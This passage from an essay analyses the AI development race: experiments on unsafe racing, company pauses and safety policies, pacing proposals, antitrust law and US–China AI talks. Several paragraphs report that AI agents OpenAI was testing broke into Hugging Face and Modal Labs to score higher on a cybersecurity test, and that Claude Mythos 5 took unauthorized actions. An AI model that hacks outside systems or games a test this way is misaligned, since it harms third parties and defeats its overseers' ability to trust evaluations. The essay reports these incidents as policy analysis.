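In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three AI models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the place of human players as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with more than 300 turns, and both sides chose their moves at the same time. AI models can replay a crisis far more often than busy officials can. But these games were about nuclear escalation, not a race to develop a technology, and how AI models play leaders is poor evidence of how human leaders would behave.

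### Measuring the choice between safe and unsafe

Unlike war games, which produce stories, experiments can count the choices people make. Economists have found that people in contests often take more risks when they have little chance of winning or when the winner takes everything. But few experiments have studied races in which participants make a choice about safety. Fernández Domingos and Han, who had 338 participants race in pairs, describe direct evidence as limited.

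An unsafe choice in the game moved a player forward faster and earned the player more in every round. It also raised the chance that the player would win and then lose everything, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The payoffs show how much each pair stood to lose. In a race of average length, nine rounds, two players who were always safe would each earn 59 units, made up of 9 from the rounds and half of the 100-unit prize. If both were always unsafe, they would tie again, and their expected earnings would depend on the maximum risk:

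| Maximum risk of losing everything | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

When the maximum risk was 10%, two reckless players did slightly better than two careful ones, so their race was not a failure of cooperation. When it was 90%, two reckless players lost almost everything. The share of unsafe choices fell only from 64% in the 10% group to 56% in the 90% group, with all of the fall between 10% and 60%. A winner in the 90% group who played unsafe at the average rate had about a 50% chance of ending up with nothing.

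Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's taste for gambling would affect how safely they played. Neither prediction held. Participants' choices between gambles in a separate test did not help predict how they would race. This suggests that replacing reckless leaders with cautious ones might slow a race less than expected, though choosing between small bets is a poor measure of how cautious a leader would be.

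The rival's behaviour was a stronger predictor. If a player had just made a safe move, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the player would make an unsafe move in the next round, other factors being equal. Some of this may reflect pairs in which both players were reckless, rather than one player reacting to the other. In an analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, the odds rose by only about a third, and chance could more easily explain the result.

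The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the experiment's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, suggests. Among players who had just made a safe choice against a safe rival, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to the unsafe option. But this effect was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounted for each player's first move. Among players who had just been unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to continue. They may have been ahead because they already liked taking risks.

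The stakes were also small, with a prize worth £2. The participants were volunteers recruited online, 44% of them from South Africa. They could see their rival's moves, position and accumulated risk after every round, which no AI developer can. Most importantly, players endangered only their own winnings. A shared danger could make people more careful, or more fatalistic if they expect the rival to be careless anyway. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, binding promises and coordinated slowdowns to later experiments. Adding a disaster that strikes both players as well would test whether people can cooperate in a stag hunt when they are also competing for a prize.

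## Are AI companies racing, and can they slow down on their own?

War games and experiments give only indirect evidence of how developers would behave in a race, but AI companies now have a track record. They have sped up development and weakened earlier promises to stop, though two of them also paused training for safety reasons in 2026.

### Speed and money

Dario Amodei said in November 2026 that the leading American AI companies were rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A company that stopped for a few months could lose its place.

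A company may be progressing quickly because AI now does much of the work of building AI, rather than because it is giving up safety for speed. In 2026, METR, the evaluator that Fudenberg and Koh suggested embedding in companies, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of this to help from AI, as ABC News also reports.

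Cases in which safety and speed conflict provide better evidence. On 29 September, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) discusses that report alongside the sums at stake. In a leaked prospectus, Anthropic described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI postponed its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in the meantime. Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November and raised $81 billion, the most of any company on record.

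### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies' written policies give some idea of what they would do if a rival were less careful. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests its models for severe dangers and which safeguards they need. In April 2025, OpenAI added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised first to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

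The clause makes some sense for misuse. If criminals can already use a rival's unguarded model, guarding a similar one prevents little harm, just as a second candle does no extra damage in Conitzer's flammable house. The clause makes less sense for loss of control, because each poorly controlled system adds another chance of disaster. Rivals can also infer from the clause that if they cut their safeguards, OpenAI may follow, which is how Armstrong and colleagues expected safety to erode.

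In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures did not keep up, whether or not it was ahead of its competitors. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The third version of the policy contains a narrower promise that when Anthropic is ahead, it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" or has used up its lead.

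Both companies have in effect adopted the strategy of a hunter in the stag hunt, who stays at his post only while the others do. Anthropic's promise also requires less restraint as its lead shrinks, and little when a rival is close behind. Yet Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026 despite having close rivals, so its policy does not fully predict what it will do.

### Four interruptions in one year

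The first interruption followed an accident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and the computing company Modal Labs to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

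Anthropic then revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its top models. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that it did so "at a real competitive cost", in an essay quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

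Unlike its first interruption, Anthropic's second was not prompted by an incident. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. ABC News reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

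Outsiders cannot easily tell how much a company gives up through such a delay. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished a pretraining run and moved its computing power to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause that the chief executive had announced so publicly. Investors do not seem to have been alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

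These interruptions show that a company can stop for a while without an agreement, even with rivals close behind, but not that it would stop for long enough to lose its place. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, yet the closeness also means that a company could usually catch up after a delay of that length.

### Why a six-week delay may buy only days

The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland gives this figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) but thinks it is slightly too low.

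The gain is so small mainly because Anthropic postponed only pretraining. Its researchers can keep running experiments, looking for better algorithms and improving existing models. When pretraining starts in January, Anthropic can use whatever they have discovered in the meantime, so the finished model may be less than six weeks behind where it would have been.

If the leading AI company pauses alone, even by stopping all work, it can delay a dangerous capability by no more than its lead over the next company, unless the pause also slows that company down. Suppose three companies would reach the capability after 12, 13 and 14 months. If the first stops for six weeks, the second gets there after 13 months, so the delay is one month. The delay is still one month if the first stops for a year. If all three stop for six weeks, the delay is the full six weeks.

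Anthropic made a second commitment on 30 November. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei proposed that the law should require a longer wait, initially of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated the effect of such waits using the AI Futures Project's model, as Lifland did:

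| Waiting period | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research (Lifland) | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay before superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

A short wait has a larger effect than the longer pretraining delay because it recurs with every new model. These estimates assume that the wait applies the whole time AI is speeding up its own development. The total effect is still modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

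In his September essay, Amodei argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day wait would add about a third of a year. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the 14-day offer inadequate and supposed that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would total only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

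### Proposals to slow down together

Many people inside the companies think acting alone is not enough. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed that July by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, warns that AI's capabilities might soon grow too fast for anyone to understand or control. It says every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research.

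The writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories were asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Some signatories went further, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said that survival depended on coordinating to slow it down. Altman also said that companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

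In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan for a slowdown. First, every frontier company would give embedded outside evaluators much the same access as employees. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's. In 2023, Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind because of faster progress and the Hugging Face break-in.

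Anthropic committed to the first step, embedded evaluators, without waiting for its rivals. These evaluators are meant to examine both how a company trains its models and the finished models, report incidents, and check that the company keeps its promises. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They could help with deployment lag, since they would see a new model long before rivals did, and they could check whether a company that said it had paused had really done so.

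Altman and Brockman made a different proposal the day Anthropic announced its delay. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards in place before each increase, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

The suggested yardstick, perplexity, comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It measures how uncertain a pretrained model is about the next fragment of a text, so a lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. OpenAI measures this on private code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief, the company's loss was about 0.99 at the time of GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from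 2.7 to 2.1. A perplexity of 2.1 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.1 equally likely fragments.

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing these figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026).

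Kaplan doubted that a limit on loss would be enough. Each company measures loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.76 at one company is not comparable with 0.76 at another. Loss also does not measure the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. A limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

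Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability has risen about 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models overall. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies would probably put more effort into methods the cap didn't restrict, as the superpowers did when they froze the number of missile launchers in 1972 but kept adding warheads.

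OpenAI's essays also don't provide for outside checks. If each company scores itself on a test that only it can see, its rivals have to trust that it is keeping to the limit. Kaplan's reply adds embedded evaluators, who could watch the company run the test.

### What the White House Accord commits companies to

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with executives from the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

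- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and guard against unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three layers and makes sure staff fix any problems.

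The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice. The accord creates no legal duties, but it leaves open the possibility that these measures will become law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may build more capable models, so the accord does more to standardize precautions than to slow the race. Shared precautions could still help, because a company loses less by being careful if its rivals have to be careful too. But companies face no penalty for ignoring the accord, and an occasional outside audit would satisfy the third layer without giving anyone the continuous access that Amodei proposed.

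Under a separate voluntary framework for releases, from August, developers can give the US government a model for up to 30 days before they launch it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The company's employees may have only limited access during the review, so it would also be a kind of waiting period. But the government has not published the framework, which appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

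The government has also held companies back without their consent. Earlier that summer, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Fortune (2026) reported. Both measures restricted access to finished models, so they probably did less to slow research on later models.

### Why companies keep going

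In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues against stopping altogether because he thinks the benefits of AI are enormous, it can be built safely, and authoritarian states must not build it first. Money is another motive. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf thinks Amodei's worries are sincere but come second to commercial ambition, since they did not stop Anthropic from going public.

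A well-meaning company may also stay in the race because it believes it is safer than its rivals. One LessWrong reader illustrated this with an 80% chance of a good outcome if Anthropic builds advanced AI and 60% if a competitor does. The risk of a bad outcome is then 20% if Anthropic continues and 40% if it stops and a competitor takes its place. If every company stopped, there would be no risk, at least for the time being. With these numbers, a company that cared only about reducing the risk should stop first if it thought there was more than a 50% chance that its rivals would follow. If it thought its rivals were just as careful as itself, any chance of their following would be enough.

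### The race to the top

Amodei's main argument for taking part is that a careful company can make its rivals more careful, which he calls the "race to the top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some people choose to work there because of it, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

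If a safety measure attracts good researchers, it may be worth adopting even if no rival does, which could change the incentives in a race. Disclosure seems to spread in roughly this way, since Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. But the evidence for the recruitment effect is Amodei's own account, and the effect should be strongest for practices that are visible and require fairly little sacrifice. A long pause lacks both qualities, and a rival that hears about one can either copy it or use the time to get ahead.

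Amodei also admits that a leading company, while it has more influence over the others, speeds up the whole field by being ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, a race to the top on safety and a race to superintelligence. If even the best current safety practices are far from adequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the first race does too little good to justify speeding up the second. Amodei concedes that a company can still drive the race to the top to some extent from second place, so that race is also a weak reason for trying to be first.

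Häggström is harsher. He compares Amodei's September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour instead of stopping. After the November essay, he thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50. If the danger is that great, the companies would all still be heading for the edge even if Anthropic persuaded every rival to match its practices. Anthropic also weakened its example by dropping its pause commitments in February, which may make it easier for rivals to weaken theirs.

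Karpf objects to the idea that the industry can regulate itself at all. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit them because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. A company that invites evaluators in can also send them away. Pay is another problem. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn far less than that, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are checking. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

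Karpf's objection is stronger against voluntary evaluators than against evaluators in general. Amodei has asked governments to make evaluators compulsory, and in November he proposed a law that would also require risk assessments, outside testing, waiting periods and limits on models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. Invited evaluators can be useful in the meantime. METR, for example, found that Anthropic had doubled its speed, which was inconvenient for a company calling for a slowdown. But unless a law settles who chooses and pays the evaluators, Karpf's objection would apply to compulsory ones too.

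### What competition law allows

AI companies that agreed to slow down together might break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit output, and a pact not to train larger models for six months could look like a limit on output.

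An agreement among AI companies to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its motive is good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to weigh the benefits of competition against its dangers and said that this argument belonged in Congress. European law is more flexible, since it can permit an agreement whose benefits to consumers outweigh the harm to competition. But in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The case shows that a regulator can treat an agreement to limit technical progress as a cartel. It differs from an AI slowdown in that the carmakers were holding back a technology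 that protected the public rather than one that might endanger it.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, shows how the legal risk of cooperation depends on its form. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses some of its research, other developers do the same once they hear about it, and they resume only when they have adequate safeguards. In one version, each company decides for itself whether to pause, under pressure from the public. In another, the companies agree in advance to pause. In a third, they share an auditor whose findings bind them all, and in a fourth, the law requires them to pause. The proposal identifies antitrust law as a particular obstacle. The antitrust risk is greatest in the versions that rely on an agreement between companies, but of the voluntary versions, these are also the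 most likely to reassure a company that its rivals will stop.

Even without such an agreement, each company may lawfully decide to pause on its own and announce why. As Kaplan describes it, Pachocki proposes that companies individually adopt common limits, which may be legally safer than signing a contract. But a court can infer an agreement from what rivals say to each other, so regular meetings like those planned under the White House Accord carry some risk if the companies move from discussing safety tests to discussing the speed of development. The president's signature does not exempt them from antitrust law.

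AI companies can also legally lobby together for a law that slows all of them down, because American antitrust law protects joint petitions to the government. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Congress could help by setting a limit itself or by exempting certain safety agreements from antitrust law. An exemption would need close supervision, since a pause also protects whichever company is ahead when it begins. Smaller developers already worry that the government's unpublished rules for reviewing models will favour the large companies that took part in discussing them. They would have more reason to worry if those companies could also decide among themselves how fast anyone may advance.

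## Are the United States and China racing, and are they cooperating?

A law could stop American AI companies from racing one another, but its opponents would object that China would then overtake them. The strength of that objection depends on what China's government is trying to do, and on whether it and the American government can restrain each other.

The American and Chinese governments compete openly over AI. There is much less evidence that either has a programme to build superintelligence first, although American companies are trying to build it and some Chinese companies say they want to. The two governments have begun to talk again about the dangers of AI, but neither has promised to slow down.

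### What each government wants

A country can compete to sell the most AI, make the best chips or equip its army without trying to build superintelligence first. A country that comes second in AI exports still has an industry, but a government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance may think second place is worth nothing.

American officials have held both views. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 investigation by an AI news site, reports that senior Biden administration officials came to believe that AGI was near and that the first country to build it would dominate the rest. They tried to slow China by restricting its supply of chips. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by declaring a race for "global dominance in AI", but it describes a mostly commercial victory. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser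 on AI, defined winning as the world running on American rather than Chinese technology. Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

By September 2026, President Trump was using "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the term is not a sign that the government had adopted superintelligence as a goal.

China's State Council announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Its most detailed current strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 does mention "general artificial intelligence", but only to say that China will explore paths for developing it. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose" AI, which suggests wide usefulness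 more than superhuman ability.

Published plans are weak evidence of what a government intends, and how it uses money and chips is better evidence. A state that wanted to build superintelligence itself would probably have to concentrate computing power in one project. Transformer finds no concerted attempt by Beijing to do this. Such a project would be hard to hide, for the same reasons Katzke and Futerman give for an American one.

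Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but they have less money than their American competitors. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI, though this exaggerates the difference because Zhipu is a start-up. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. Even so, American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

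Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both argue that AGI will have to act in the physical world. A government that hears this from its leading scientists has less reason to put all its resources into ever larger language models.

The race to superintelligence seems to be mainly between American companies, with Chinese companies a few months behind. Both governments help their own companies, but mostly to strengthen their industries and militaries.

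### Who spread the idea of a race?

Transformer's investigation draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. They argue that technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China because it helped them get what they wanted from Washington.

American technology companies and opponents of AI regulation have cited competition with China to argue for government funding and looser rules. In 2017, Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have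 required safety testing, claimed that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's suggestions for Trump's Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules for training data.

Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls to keep China from building powerful AI first, while Nvidia thinks America will win by selling its technology worldwide. Each company would profit from the policy it recommends, which fits the claim that the race is a convenient argument, but their disagreement also shows that the industry has no common plan.

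The idea of an AI race can be true even if it serves the companies that promote it. American alarm about China's AI began with a real document, the State Council's 2017 plan, and some of the officials behind the first chip controls came from research institutes, not from companies selling AI. The evidence shows that companies amplified the idea of a race and profited from it, but not that they invented it.

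### The case that the race is real

The best argument that the United States and China are racing is that Chinese companies have stayed within months of American ones with far fewer chips, and commercial rivalry gives them a reason to continue even if China has no secret plan to build superintelligence. If American companies stopped, their Chinese rivals would probably keep improving their models, though perhaps more slowly without new American models to learn from.

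Developers can build dangerous AI without aiming at superintelligence. A Chinese company could match the cyberattack abilities of Anthropic's Mythos just by making its models better at programming. Washington was worried about this, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, says people are already using Chinese models in cyberattacks.

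Beijing could also change its mind. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says the Communist Party asks what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. He gives this as a reason to doubt that China is racing to AGI. But a party that thinks this way would want AGI as soon as AGI looked likely to serve those goals.

These are good reasons to expect China to keep competing if the United States slows down, but weaker reasons to think that China is about to win a race to superintelligence or that the United States must accept more danger to prevent that. The United States has overestimated a rival's progress before, when it raced for about two years to beat a German atomic bomb programme that had effectively ended.

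### How talk of a race could start one

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the claim that the United States and China are racing for decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because believing it could make it true. Whether that can happen depends on which game, in the game-theory sense, the two countries are playing.

In Conitzer's stag hunt, racing is worth −0.5, while pacing is worth 0 if the rival also paces and −1.5 if the rival races. Pacing is the better choice only if the chance that the rival will race is below one in three. Suppose American officials put that chance at 20%. Pacing is then worth −0.3 on average, so they pace. If lobbyists persuade them that the chance is 40%, pacing is worth −0.6 and they race instead. Chinese officials who had been willing to pace then see the Americans racing and race too, and the Americans conclude that the higher estimate was correct.

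In a prisoner's dilemma, rhetoric doesn't change the outcome, because both sides would race anyway. Anyone who blames the race on rhetoric therefore assumes that at least one government would hold back if it trusted the other.

Some evidence suggests that the talk has made restraint harder. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said that its first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. In Washington, conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for discussing AI regulation alongside two Chinese scientists. These are anecdotes, but they suggest how hawks in each country can make it harder for people in the other to argue for restraint.

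The effect of the chip controls is harder to judge. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia chips they are still allowed to buy because they are trying to build their own. This effort could be a response to American pressure, but China had been trying to reduce its dependence on foreign chips since well before 2022.

### How the first talks lapsed

In October 2022, the Biden administration sharply restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Thirteen months later, the two governments agreed to hold formal talks on AI, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024 and achieved little.

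Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes an American team of technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign policy officials at the talks. Tarun Chhabra, one of the Americans in charge, had helped create the chip controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier climate talks had done, while the Americans wanted a specialized discussion of security risks.

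Later that year in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. They probably gave up little by agreeing, since neither country is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. The 1972 limits on missile defence were easy to accept for a similar reason.

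The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), someone who had urged Trump's team to continue them recalled that the new administration was "far more laissez-faire" and did not seem interested.

In February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at a summit in Paris. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. The declaration was not binding and contained little about catastrophic risks, so the American refusal mattered mostly as a sign that Washington did not want international rules.

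### Why the talks restarted

The administration changed its position in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic revealed its Mythos model, which alarmed officials in both countries. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to open government talks on AI. But by September, the two countries had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue. That month, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) called for practical cooperation alongside competition.

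Bessent gave a different reason for China's interest. He told CNBC during the May summit that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that keeping this lead was "of utmost importance" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The lead would not have given the United States a reason of its own to resume talks, but the alarm over Mythos explains why both countries did.

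Mythos had some of the effect of a warning shot, although it was not an accident. The two governments started talking, but neither slowed down, which fits Tan's view that fear alone will not stop a race.

Nobody involved seems to have expected much trust. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), David Edelman, who has taken part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts, described a dialogue built "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, the consultant Paul Triolo predicted that officials would at most agree on some basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model. He still told Reuters that it was "now or never".

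During Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides had agreed on that name. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The difference in name matters little, but the two governments will need to agree on definitions of less obvious terms for the incident channel.

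Despite the agreement, Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, and their governments emphasized different things afterwards. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account, and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives China's.

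| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Military AI** | The leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI should not take major military action on its own | No mention of a military agreement |
| **Safety** | The military agreement includes other safeguards, which Bessent did not describe | Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control |
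| **Competition** | American companies must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models | No mention of competition over AI |

These accounts are compatible, since Xi's phrase about human control could cover weapons. But a government is hard to hold to a promise that only the other side has described. The military pledge is potentially much broader than the Lima pledge, which applied only to nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. An officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds is "involved" in the decision, and a rival has no obvious way to check whether the officer did even that. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

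Even a perfectly kept pledge would limit only how armed forces use their AI systems, so it would not slow companies' development of more capable AI.

Xi called for coordination, whereas Trump told foreign leaders on the day the two met that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Xi may sound more cooperative than Trump, but he did not offer to limit Chinese development. The country that is behind also has more to gain from rules that restrain the one ahead, so calling for them is not proof of greater concern about safety.

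Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again. The new measures also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power, which the earlier controls missed. Bessent presented competition and the military pledge as separate matters. This makes some sense, because a safety channel that depended on a trade deal would fail whenever the deal did. Separating them also keeps the chip dispute, which does most to make China feel contained, out of the safety talks. The meeting went ahead, but analysts told CNA that the restrictions would test the improvement in relations (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

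### What an incident channel can do

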